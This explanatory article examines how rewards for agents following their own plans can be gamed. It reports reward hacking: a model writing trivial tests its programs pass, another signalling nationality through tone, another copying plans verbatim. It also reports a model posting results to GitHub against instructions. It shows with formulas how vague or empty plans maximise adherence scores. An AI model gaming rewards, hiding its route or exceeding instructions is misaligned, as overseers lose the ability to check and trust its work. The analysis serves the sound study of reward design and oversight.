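# Vague, generic and self-fulfilling plans: how rewards for following a plan are gamed

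## Plans, executors and why following the plan is rewarded

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like open files, run programs or search the web, and read the results. Many agents write a plan, a text that lists the steps they will take, before they act. The planner is the model, or part of a model, that writes the plan, and the executor is the model, or part of a model, that works on the task with the plan in view. The step-by-step record of the executor's actions is called a trajectory. Plan adherence is how closely the trajectory matches the plan, regardless of whether the plan is good.

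Some developers now train agents with an adherence reward, which rises the more closely an agent follows its plan. An agent can earn more of this reward by carrying out its plans more faithfully or by writing plans that are hard to fail.

### Fixing a bug with a plan

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports being charged twice for delivery after taking an item out of her basket and putting it back, and an agent has to fix the bug. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine in most bug-fixing agents' standing instructions: navigate, reproduce, patch, validate. Here, the agent would find the code that calculates delivery charges, write a test that removes and re-adds an item, check that it fails, edit the code, then run that test again along with some new ones.

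Nothing forces the model to follow the routine. It chooses each action based on everything in its context, so the plan may influence it less as error messages and file contents accumulate. Liu and colleagues show one run in which the model follows the plan, goes back to patch some corner cases, and fixes the bug. In another, it goes straight from navigation to patching and submits without reproducing the bug or validating the patch, and the bug remains.

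The same study also covers 21,120 trajectories from four models, which is stronger evidence than two picked examples. Agents fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan, and more when the researchers reminded them of it every few steps. Trajectories that ended in a fix also followed the plan more closely, though this may be partly because simple bugs make it easier both to follow the plan and to succeed. Agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. Performance is therefore a reason to want agents to follow a plan, but only when the plan is decent.

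### Rewarding the result and rewarding the route

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, a method for training agents that plan, have the model make sixteen attempts at each task. Where a task has several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes each action towards the largest expected sum

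r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action therefore collects credit for whatever follows it. If the early action is writing a plan and a later reward is for matching that plan, the second shapes the first.

The dispute over what a reward should measure is older. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, describes two ends of a range. Outcome-based supervision optimises a system on how well its results turn out, while process-based supervision judges whether each piece of the work is the right thing to do, given an understanding of the task. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they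 had watched a hundred similar telescopes unfold. For the shop's bug, an outcome reward depends on whether the double charge is gone at the end, and a process reward depends on whether the reproduction test is sound and the edit is sensible.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic problems. A model trained on answers alone got 23.5% of final answers wrong, against 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the best model that had learned from answers alone, starting from a handful of worked examples, still had a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are noisy, with the first ranging from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether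 one or both human raters had to spot an error. The gap also narrowed, to 5.5%, when training used a reward model (a model that scores outputs) that had itself learned only from final answers, but a correct answer is still weak evidence of a correct method.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only its final answer. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the advantage of process reward models becomes less clear when a model trains against them directly. Outcome rewards can do better in that setting, and the noisier step scores may lead to severe gaming.

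An adherence reward is a kind of process reward, but it scores each step against the plan, whereas the human raters in the arithmetic study checked each step against what they knew of arithmetic. In many systems, the same training run produces both the plan and the steps.

### What an overseer gets from an approved plan

The overseer is the person or system that reads plans to approve, correct or monitor the work. In Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson on the company's coding agent, the overseer is an engineer. The agent can read the code but cannot edit it until the engineer accepts a plan. The engineer asks what the change could break and which step is riskiest, and sends the plan back until a colleague who never saw the conversation could carry it out. The sample plan lists three files, the order of work, one service's limit of fifty requests a second,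 and the test that will prove the result. After approving a plan, the engineer saves it beside the code, and a later review checks the finished change against it.

All this effort is useful only if the executor follows the plan. Suppose the agent gets approval for a plan to correct the delivery calculation, finds this awkward, and makes the basket page hide the second charge instead. Or suppose it pastes in a published fix for the same bug that it recalls from its training data. The customer's complaint may go away in either case, but the engineer approved neither route and had no chance to check it in advance. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues give much the same reason for measuring adherence, because a correct fix could come from sound strategy or from memorised benchmark answers, and the fix alone does not show which.

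The stakes are higher on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack but published them on GitHub. The company warns that steps which each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, also relies on judging in foresight. An overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks beforehand, regardless of the outcome, so the agent learns only strategies that the overseer can follow. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the agent can discover. Top players thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a blunder until the game was over, and an agent confined to plans that look good in advance would probably not have found it.

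A more ordinary objection is that the planner writes the plan when it knows least about the task. If the plan is to repair the shop's delivery module but the fault turns out to be in the discount module, an executor that follows the plan won't fix it. Anthropic allows for this by telling engineers to update the saved plan whenever the work departs from it. An overseer can accept departures that are declared, but undeclared ones defeat the purpose of approving the plan. A training signal that only rewards matching the plan does not distinguish between declared and undeclared departures.

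### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation, made by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward function with the proxy used in training. Each function ranks policies, or rules for how to act, by the average reward they earn. The pair of functions is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

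In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans just the other two rooms gets 0 and 2. The two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, as long as each policy either cleans a room or skips it.

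Suppose the true reward for the shop's bug is a working fix. One policy writes a plan that names the delivery module, finds that the fault is elsewhere, departs from the plan and fixes the bug. Another writes a plan so vague that nearly any work would satisfy it, follows it completely and leaves the bug in place. Adherence is hackable because it ranks the second policy higher, while the true reward ranks the first higher.

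That verdict is less damning than it sounds, because almost every pair of reward functions is hackable by this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the full set of policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. A pair counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise one reward and lower the other, even if training would never find that switch, and they concede that this makes the definition conservative. With adherence rewards, whether training finds such a switch depends a good deal on whether the writer of the plan receives any of the credit.

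### Who gets the credit

Some developers reward only the executor for following the plan, some reward the planner as well, and others train one model to both plan and execute.

In *PilotRL*, the first stage of training rewards only the executor. A larger outside model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans, and a language model acting as judge scores each action 0, 1 or 2 for how well it complies with the current step. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes a similar stage for a system that writes research reports. The planner stays fixed, its plans are written before training begins, and the executor earns part of its reward by covering the key points declared in each plan. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) also keeps the planner frozen while the executor learns to understand and follow its plans. Because the planner is not trained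 in these stages, the reward cannot push it toward writing easy plans. The executor may still learn to satisfy a step in the easiest way its wording allows, but it cannot change the step.

Freezing the planner does not completely rule out gaming. In both *PilotRL* and *Memory Intelligence Agent*, the planner revises its plan after seeing what the executor has done, so the executor has some influence over the next plan. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model can learn to exploit this kind of influence over a frozen model. They trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, and rewarded it according to the decisions that a frozen second model made from the summaries. The summariser learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Applying this result to plans is an extrapolation.

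Once the executor can follow plans, Lu and colleagues train the planner. The judge scores each plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, standard format and executability. Executability means how clearly and easily the agent can adhere to the plan, judged by whether the executor's actions match it. This stage does reward the planner for writing plans that are easy to match, but only weakly. The total reward adds normalised scores for format, task performance and plan quality, so if the three are weighted equally, executability makes up about a ninth of the total. A final stage drops the plan scores and rewards only format and task performance.

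Averaged over six benchmarks, the three models that Lu and colleagues trained this way scored 2.8 to 7.1 points higher than the same models trained without planning or plan rewards. But that comparison changes several things at once, and we can't tell from it whether the plans became easier to match during training.

In *Plan Before Search* (2026), the same model writes the plan and carries it out. It lists sub-questions, then thinks and searches through them one by one, and the plan reward measures how much the wording of each sub-question overlaps with the thinking at that step. Overlap past a threshold earns no extra reward, so the model gains little by copying the plan word for word into its thinking. The model is also rewarded for following the plan only when its final answer has earned nothing, so a matched plan can't add to the reward for a correct answer. But the formula has no term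 for what the sub-questions ask, and the model is free to choose the sub-questions it has to match.

In the closest experimental parallel to this last arrangement, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write test cases for a programming problem and then write a program that had to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose while its score on independent, hidden tests stayed low. When the researchers kept the same rewards but no longer credited the test-writing step for the program passing, measured reward was lower and the programs did better on the hidden tests.

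The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it, and they suspect that this affected what it learned. Tests are also stricter than plans, because a computer can run them. The same mechanism still applies to plans, though. The model set its own standard, was rewarded for meeting it, and lowered the standard while keeping every part of it formally correct.

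One way to avoid this is to stop rewarding adherence to the plan. *WebAnchor* (2026), a system for answering questions from the web, trains the executor on an already optimised plan but gives it a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The executor therefore gets no reward just for following an easy plan. But it also has no incentive to return to the plan if it finds another route to the answer, and the overseer who approved the plan again sees a correct result without knowing how it was reached.

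An overseer who needs the approved plan followed has good reason to reward adherence. Adherence depends partly on what the plan demands, so if the reward also reaches the planner, the planner can earn it by writing plans that cannot be failed, unless something prevents it.

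## How plan adherence is scored, and what each score lets through

To reward an agent for following its plan, a developer needs a rule that scores a trajectory against the plan. Some developers write a program that counts things it can detect, and others ask a judge model for a score. Either way, the rule will give full marks to some behaviour the developer did not intend, so it is useful to know how little a planner or an executor can do and still get full marks.

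### Counting phases

Liu and colleagues use a program rather than a judge to measure how closely bug-fixing agents follow the standard plan of navigating, reproducing, patching and validating. It labels each action with a phase. Opening or searching files is navigation, and editing the application is patching. Writing or running a new test is reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the application and validation if it comes after. Running tests that were already in the repository counts as a phase outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and agreement across the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

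The program then works out three fractions. If m is the number of phases in the plan, they are:

phase compliance = (planned phases that appear at least once) / m

order compliance = (longest series of planned phases whose first appearances come in the planned order) / m

phase fidelity = m / (distinct phases in the plan and the trajectory combined)

The overall score, plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

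In one published run, the agent never fixed the bug but scores about 0.91 for plan compliance. It spends steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce the bug in code it has not yet read, navigates in steps 5 to 7, attempts an edit at step 8 and first validates at step 10. The plan's order is navigate, reproduce, edit, validate, so the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising series in that list has three of the four steps (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. Phase compliance is 1 because all four phases appear, and phase fidelity is 1 because Liu and colleagues describe no work outside the plan. Plan compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores, ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.91.

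The run that jumped from navigation straight to patching has a phase compliance of 0.5. Its order compliance is also 0.5, because a skipped phase can't count as in order, and its overall score is 0.63. Liu and colleagues chose the geometric mean to stop a high score on one fraction from making up for a low score on another, but it fully prevents this only when one of the fractions is zero. The run that began with reproduction scored 0.75 on one fraction and 1 on the other two, so its overall score was 0.91.

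An executor needs only one action per phase to score 1. To fix the shop's double delivery charge, it could open any file, write a test that checks that the basket page loads, change one line of the delivery code, and run the same test again. The plan calls for a test that fails on the buggy code, but the program checks only that the executor added a new test before its first edit.

The researchers wrote the plans in this study, so the agent could not make them easier to follow. If an agent wrote its own plan and was scored with the same formulas, leaving out phases that it then carried out would lower its score, because phase fidelity penalises unplanned work. For example, if the plan was only to patch and the agent navigated, patched and validated, fidelity would be 1/3 and the overall score 0.69. But the phase labels come from the plan, so a plan with the single phase "work on the code"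 would cover every action the agent is likely to take, and all three fractions would be 1 whichever of those actions it took.

Fidelity also drops when an agent takes a useful step that isn't in the plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the repository's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider useful, but this lowered their scores until the researchers added that step to the plan. A high score doesn't reliably mean the bug was fixed, either. The link between compliance and success was statistically significant for only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse when it complied more, though that could be chance. It tends to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it more often fails to fix.

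Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be a signal about the process, not an objective to maximise. But they also suggest using it for supervision in training, so the distinction is subtle.

### Obedience and results in PilotRL

Lu and colleagues do maximise adherence, for part of the time. Each of PilotRL's three stages adds up a different set of normalised scores.

| Stage | Who writes the plan | Parts of the reward | Who earns credit for adherence |
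|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3 | format, adherence, task performance | the executor only |
| 2 | the model in training | format, plan quality, task performance | the planner too, through "executability" |
| 3 | the model in training | format, task performance | neither |

A single model learns both to plan and to act, so stage 2 rewards it when its own plan and actions match. Stage 3 still trains one model to do both, but removes that reward.

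The format score is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Task performance is 2 for finishing the task directly, 1 for finishing with detours, and 0 for failing. Stage 1 adds the judge's adherence score of 0, 1 or 2 for each action. The instructions for a score of 1, partial compliance, are lenient. If a step recommends several tools, using one of them is enough, provided the action does not contradict the plan as a whole.

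Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally. An executor that follows every step and fails the task earns 1 for format, 1 for adherence and 0 for performance, a total of 2. An executor that ignores the plan and solves the task directly also earns 2. If it ignores the plan and solves the task with a detour, it earns 1.5, less than the executor that followed the plan and failed. The problem is limited because a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the plans in stage 1, and following them will usually be a good idea. But the reward is only as good as those plans, and DeepSeek-V3 also acts as the judge and simulates the agent's environment. If it is wrong about how a task works, the same mistake can enter the plan, the feedback and the score.

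An executor that departs from the plan also loses marks only for that action, because the planner rewrites the remaining steps after each action, starting from wherever the executor has ended up.

In stage 2 the judge gives the plan up to 5 points each for correctness, executability and standard format. Executability depends partly on whether the executor followed the plan, which is reasonable because an agent that can't follow a plan may well have received a confusing one. But a wrong plan that the executor follows perfectly could score 1, 5 and 5, for the same total of 11 as a correct plan that the executor ignores, which could score 5, 1 and 5. Only the task performance score would then distinguish the two plans.

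A planner can score well on all of this by restating the task. In ALFWorld, one of the training environments, the agent types commands to act in a simulated house, such as opening a cupboard or heating an object. If the task is to put a hot apple in the fridge, the plan could be to find the apple, heat it and put it in the fridge. This plan should not lose points for format or clarity, and almost any search of the kitchen counts as following its first step. If the executor succeeds, the plan also looks correct, even though it gave the executor no new information.

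Scoring plans did help overall. The three trained models averaged 69.58 across the benchmarks, against 66.57 when Lu and colleagues skipped stage 2 and trained for the same total time. They also plot one model's plan-quality score during training, which rises clearly in stage 2. But the plot has only a single curve for the score, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from correctness and how much from plans that were easier to match.

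### Counting shared words

The plan reward in *Plan Before Search* compares each sub-question with the thinking at that step, using a measure of shared words known as F1:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the sub-question + words in the thinking)

F1 is 1 when the two texts have the same words and 0 when they have none in common. The system counts tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, but whole words are close enough for working out examples. The alignment score S is the average F1 over the sub-questions. The plan reward is 1 if S is above 0.25, and S otherwise.

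The whole reward is:

reward = answer score + [only if the answer score is 0] × (0.1 × format reward + 0.1 × plan reward)

The answer score is also an F1, between the model's answer and the correct one. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.2, for tidy formatting and a matched plan. An answer that overlaps slightly with the correct one and scores below 0.2 earns less than a well-planned answer that is completely wrong. Such low scores need a long, rambling answer, so this is probably rare.

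The paper prints one successful run, for the question of who built the ship of the explorer who led the first crossing of Greenland's interior. The third sub-question is "Find out who designed and built this ship", and the thinking at that step is "Finally, I need to find out who designed and built the Fram." The sub-question has 8 words and the thinking has 12. They share 6, so F1 is 12/20, or 0.6. The first two steps score about 0.89 and 0.64, so the average is 0.71, nearly three times the threshold.

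Here is what different kinds of thinking would earn in plan credit if the final answer were completely wrong:

| Thinking at each step | S | Credit without the threshold | Credit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sub-question, word for word | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| as in the printed run | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| every word of the sub-question, plus five times as many others | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0.100 |
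| a few shared words | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Without the threshold, copying earns more than three times as much as thinking at length about the same sub-question, because every extra word lowers F1. The researchers tried this version on one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which began copying its plan verbatim into its thinking around step 90 of training, and the score they were tracking fell from 0.6 to 0.1.

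It may seem surprising that a bonus of at most 0.1, available only for wrong answers, could wreck a training run. The likely explanation is the training algorithm. Both this system and PilotRL use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which strengthens or weakens each attempt at a task according to its advantage within a group of attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

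*Plan Before Search* uses groups of five attempts. Suppose all five answers are wrong, four attempts have an overlap of 0.3, and the fifth copies its plan. Without the threshold, the first four earn 0.13 each and the copier earns 0.20, which gives the copier an advantage of 2. If the fifth attempt had instead found the right answer and earned 1, its advantage would also be 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. On questions that the model always gets wrong, training therefore reinforces copying as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer. With the threshold, all five attempts earn 0.20, so no attempt is reinforced.

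The researchers say the threshold eliminates this way of hacking the reward. It does remove the reason to copy more once the threshold is cleared, but copying is still the safest way to clear it, and the printed run repeats its sub-questions almost word for word. A thought that contains the whole sub-question clears the threshold until it is seven times as long as the sub-question. Paraphrasing is riskier. In one failed run, the sub-question is "Identify when Pam tells Jim how she feels", and the thinking is about the specific moment where "Pam reveals her feelings to Jim". The meaning is nearly the same, but the F1 is only about 0.24. The measure rewards shared vocabulary, which is a fairly weak sign that the plan is guiding the reasoning.

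The score also checks only the model's thinking, so a model could repeat the sub-question there, search for something unrelated, and still earn full plan credit. It doesn't penalize repetition within the plan either. In the run about Pam and Jim, the first sub-question is when she tells him and the second is at which moment or in which episode this happens, which both ask the same thing. The least a model could do for full credit is write a single sub-question that repeats the user's question, then repeat it again in a thought.

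Even so, removing the plan reward lowered accuracy on questions that need several searches, from 37.0% to 35.3% for one model and from 36.9% to 34.4% for another. Raising the overlap threshold to 0.5 lowered average accuracy over all seven test sets from 43.0% to 42.0%, and raising it to 0.75 lowered it to 41.6%. These differences are small, but there is no sign that requiring closer overlap would produce a better agent.

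### Full marks for having no plan

DeepEval's *Plan Adherence* metric is for developers testing agents they have already built. A language model extracts the task and the plan from the agent's trace, a log of its reasoning and actions. It then scores how well the actions fit the plan, from 0 to 1. The default passing threshold is 0.5. If nothing in the trace states or clearly implies a plan, the score is 1.

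DeepEval's documentation explains that an agent without a plan gets a perfect score because there is nothing to adhere to, and warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace doesn't show the agent's reasoning. Nous, a software library for evaluating agents, also instructs its judge to give 1.0 when the agent stated no explicit plan.

Giving a run without a plan a score of 1 does little harm when the score is used for diagnosis. The developer sees a suspicious 1, opens the trace, finds no plan, and fixes the logging. The agent gains nothing from the score. "Not applicable" would arguably be a clearer result, since an average over many runs will hide the runs without plans, but a careful developer can work around that.

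In training, no one reads the trace, and the score directly updates the agent. The agent can avoid the risk of falling short of a plan by stating none, which always scores 1. Suppose five attempts at a task are equally successful. Four state a plan and get 0.8 for following it, and the fifth states none and gets 1. The fifth attempt has an advantage of 2, the same as the copier's above, and training makes the other four less likely. Over many tasks, the agent would learn to stop writing plans, and its average adherence score would rise.

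Another version of the metric makes the gap easier to see. In it, a dedicated judging model called Jev answers three multiple-choice questions:

- whether the agent carried out every step of its plan in order, which counts double
- whether it took any major action outside the plan
- how strictly it followed the plan, on five levels from no adherence to perfect adherence

An agent that states a five-step plan, does four of the steps and adds nothing else gets 0 for the first question and 1 for the second. If Jev rates its adherence as strong, the second-highest level, and the levels are evenly spaced, that rating is worth 0.75. The weighted average is then (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.44, which is a fail. An agent with no plan gets 1 in this version too.

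Adding DeepEval's plan-quality score would not help, because that metric also returns 1 when it finds no plan. A developer could instead give 0 for a missing plan, much as *Plan Before Search* withholds its format reward from any run that lacks one. That would get the agent to write something, but "I will work through the task and check the result" would count as a plan, and almost any run carries it out.

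### The plan as the fixed side of the comparison

All of these scores take the plan as given and measure the trajectory against it, often by design. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instructs its judge to score adherence to the declared plan from 0 to 3 and to ignore the plan's quality and whether the task succeeded. Retries and extra actions do not lower the score unless they displace a planned step. If the executor openly revises the plan, the judge scores the trajectory against the revised version.

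Scoring planning and execution separately helps to diagnose a failure, because a single score would not show which of the two had failed. It works less well for training. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) uses a separate adherence score as a reward. A model solving a mathematics problem first writes a "preplan", which analyses the type of problem, and then a plan for solving it. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the plan follows the preplan, and is told to give a low score to a correct plan that ignores the preplan.

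Of these scores, only that judge's is meant to test whether the preplan guided the plan. The judge should give a 5 only if the plan would have been different had the preplan suggested a different approach. But it sees only one preplan and one plan, so it has to guess what the model would have written given a different preplan.

PilotRL's second stage comes closest to scoring the plan itself, because correctness is part of the score, but the judge bases correctness on how the run turned out.

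## Vague plans: why ruling out less earns more

A planner that shares the reward for following its plan can raise its score by changing the plan, most easily by making it require less.

### A plan as a set of trajectories

A plan's set consists of the trajectories the executor could produce on a task that the judge would count as following the plan. The plan rules out all the others. The set depends on the judge as well as the plan's wording, since a lenient judge accepts trajectories that a strict one rejects.

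Suppose an executor tries 100 times to fix the shop's double delivery charge. In 60 runs it corrects the delivery calculation, and in 30 it corrects the discount calculation. In the other 10 it changes neither and hides the second charge on the basket page.

| Plan | Runs that follow it |
|---|---|
| Correct the delivery calculation | 60 |
| Correct the delivery or the discount calculation | 90 |
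| Change the code so that the customer sees only one charge | 100 |

Each plan's set contains the set of the plan above it, so the count can only go up. In general, if plan q's set contains plan p's set, any run that follows p also follows q, and

P(the run follows q) ≥ P(the run follows p).

The same holds for graded scores, as long as every run scores at least as high against q as against p. A planner rewarded only for adherence therefore does best with a plan that excludes nothing, because every run scores 1 against it.

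This argument treats the 100 runs as fixed, but the executor reads the plan, so changing the plan changes the runs. A firm instruction to correct the delivery calculation might get 85 runs to do so, while the looser plan gives the executor less direction and only 80 runs touch either calculation. A narrower plan can therefore score higher than a broader one when both exclude something. But no plan can score higher than one that excludes nothing, and a specific plan can tie with it only by asking for something the executor does every time.

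A vague plan also affects the engineer who approves it, because she approves everything it allows. By accepting the third plan in the table, she has approved hiding the charge on the basket page, which she would probably have rejected if the plan had mentioned it.

### Popper on theories that forbid nothing

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) made the same point about theories in *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science. He argued that a good theory prohibits certain events, and that "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." One of his examples compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save a child. Alfred Adler's psychological theory explains both by feelings of inferiority, because one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both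 actions, neither could count against it. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the sun by an amount that astronomers could check during an eclipse, and their measurements could have shown that the theory was wrong.

Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the more informative a theory is, the less likely it is to be true. He wanted scientists to prefer improbable theories and then test them hard. An adherence reward instead favors plans that are likely to be matched, and a planner can make a match more likely by removing content from the plan.

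The comparison has limits. An executor reads its plan and may act differently because of it, whereas Einstein's theory has no effect on the stars. A plan can also rule out a great deal and still be terrible. "Rewrite the delivery module in another programming language" rules out nearly everything, including the correct one-line fix. Popper also wanted bold theories to come close to the truth, and the equivalent for a plan is that following it solves the task.

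### Empty, vague, hedged and unfailable plans

Planners can avoid ruling things out in several ways, and a check that catches one of them may miss the others.

An empty plan obviously rules out nothing. The plan may be missing, which DeepEval's metric scores as perfect, or it may only restate the task, as in "complete the task". A judge that reads the plan before the run starts should easily catch either case.

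A vague plan uses words without clear limits, such as "investigate the double charge, then fix it as appropriate". This plan does rule out editing the code before reading any of it, because that would skip the investigation. But the judge has to decide what "appropriate" covers, usually after seeing what the executor did. By then almost any edit with a reason attached will look appropriate.

A hedged plan names a specific fix and then allows anything else, such as "correct the delivery calculation, or do whatever else works". Every run fits it, so it excludes as little as an empty plan. It is harder to catch than an empty plan, though, because a judge looking for named modules will find one, and an engineer reading quickly will think she has approved a delivery fix. A plan that lists a limited alternative, such as "correct the delivery or the discount calculation", still rules out 10 of the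 100 runs above.

Some plans consist of steps that cannot fail, like "consider the possible causes". This step rules out runs that never consider causes, but the executor can satisfy it by writing one sentence and then make any edits. For nearly every run the step rules out, it allows another with the same edits, the same remaining bug and one extra sentence. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues' model learned to write trivial tests that were correct but did not rule out bad programs.

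A step that the executor can always carry out may still be useful. "Run the existing delivery tests before editing" is easy to follow, but the results may show where the fault is and give the engineer a record to check. "Consider the possible causes" may not change anything that happens afterwards.

A real plan may mix several of these. "Review the delivery code, consider the possible causes and make the necessary changes" names a module, adds a step that cannot fail and ends with a phrase that permits any edit.

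### Adding a reward for solving the task

Developers rarely reward adherence alone, and a reward for solving the task should discourage plans that are no help. How much it discourages them depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner can write one of two plans:

| | Chance that the run follows the plan | Chance that the run solves the task |
|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | 0.6 | 0.7 |
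| Vague plan | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The specific plan is better for the user, who wants the bug fixed. Let w be the share of the total weight that adherence carries, so that

reward = w × adherence + (1 − w) × success.

On average the specific plan earns 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w, and the vague plan earns w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.4w. The vague plan therefore earns more when w, the weight on adherence, is above 0.2. At w = 0.3, for example, the vague plan earns 0.72 and the specific plan earns 0.67. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, because switching to the vague plan raises the training reward and lowers the success rate.

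For any two such plans, the break-even weight is

w* = success lost / (success lost + adherence gained),

which here is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. A developer who knew both numbers could choose a weight below w*. But the planner is not limited to two plans. If another vague plan gains the same 0.4 in adherence and loses only 0.01 in success, the break-even weight falls to about 0.024. A weight that is safe against one vague plan may therefore be unsafe against a slightly better one.

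Published reward weights can also mislead, because parts of the reward that every attempt earns in full don't affect which plan wins. In PilotRL's second stage, the score for how easily the executor can match the plan is about a ninth of the total if the three main parts count equally. But once the model has learned to produce the right layout, all attempts earn the same marks for format. If the judge's correctness score also tracks success, the matching score makes up a fifth of what still varies, which is the break-even weight in the example. The published weight is therefore less reassuring than it looks. This doesn't show that PilotRL's planner became vague, because its real plans have different adherence and success rates from those in the example.

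If adherence is rewarded only when the run solves the task, an easy plan earns nothing when it fails, but a vague plan can still earn more than a specific one. If that is the whole reward, and following the plan is independent of solving the task, the specific plan earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the vague plan earns 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60. Independence is a pessimistic assumption for the specific plan, because following a good plan ought to help. But only 0.6 of the runs follow the specific plan, so even if all of them succeed, it earns 0.6 and at best ties with the vague plan.

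The condition does somewhat better as a bonus on top of a separate reward for success. *Plan Before Search* uses the opposite condition and pays its plan reward only when the answer earns nothing. With the same numbers and the same assumption of independence, the break-even weights are:

| When the planner is paid for adherence | Vague plan wins when w is above |
|---|---|
| On every run | 0.20 |
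| Only on solved tasks | 0.36 |
| Only on failed tasks | 0.31 |

Both conditions give the developer more room, but the vague plan still earns more reward if the weight is high enough or if vagueness reduces success by less than it does here.

### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the planner gains when its plan is followed, that the judge doesn't penalise vagueness, that a vague plan reduces success only slightly, and that training explores widely enough to find vague plans.

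#### The planner gains from adherence

Some developers freeze the planner, which is the cleanest way to stop it from learning to write vaguer plans, but this also prevents the plans from improving.

Developers can bring the incentive back without training the planner. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the planner's instructions, scores each for adherence, and keeps the version with the highest score. If some versions produce vaguer plans, the team will tend to pick one of those, even if it meant to use the metric only for diagnosis.

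#### The judge does not penalise vagueness

An adherence judge is right to give full marks when an executor follows a vague plan. If the plan was to "investigate and fix as appropriate", and the executor investigated and made a reasonable fix, it followed the plan. Penalising vagueness means asking the judge a separate question about the plan itself.

Some developers tell the judge to check for specifics. *PaperGym* (2026), a method for training models to write research plans, instructs its judge to check that each relevant part of a plan includes full details of how to implement it, and adds, "There should be no vague terms, ambiguity, or lack of clarity." *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to turn published research into new proposals, warns its reward judge not to be fooled by a plan that merely claims to satisfy the criteria. The judge has to check whether, how and why the plan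 meets each one.

Instructions like these probably help, but a weak judge may apply them badly. The judge in *PaperGym* is a frozen copy of the model in training, except for the smallest model, which graded its own plans so unreliably that a larger model replaced it as judge.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) gives some idea of how lenient such judges can be. It compared the grades several language models gave to tax strategies written by other models with a tax expert's grades. On a scale where 1 means two graders ranked the strategies in the same order, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 each scored 0.48 and Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 0.30. Claude 4 never gave a zero and graded half the strategies higher than the expert did. When models graded a single step instead of a whole strategy, agreement with the expert was 0.89.

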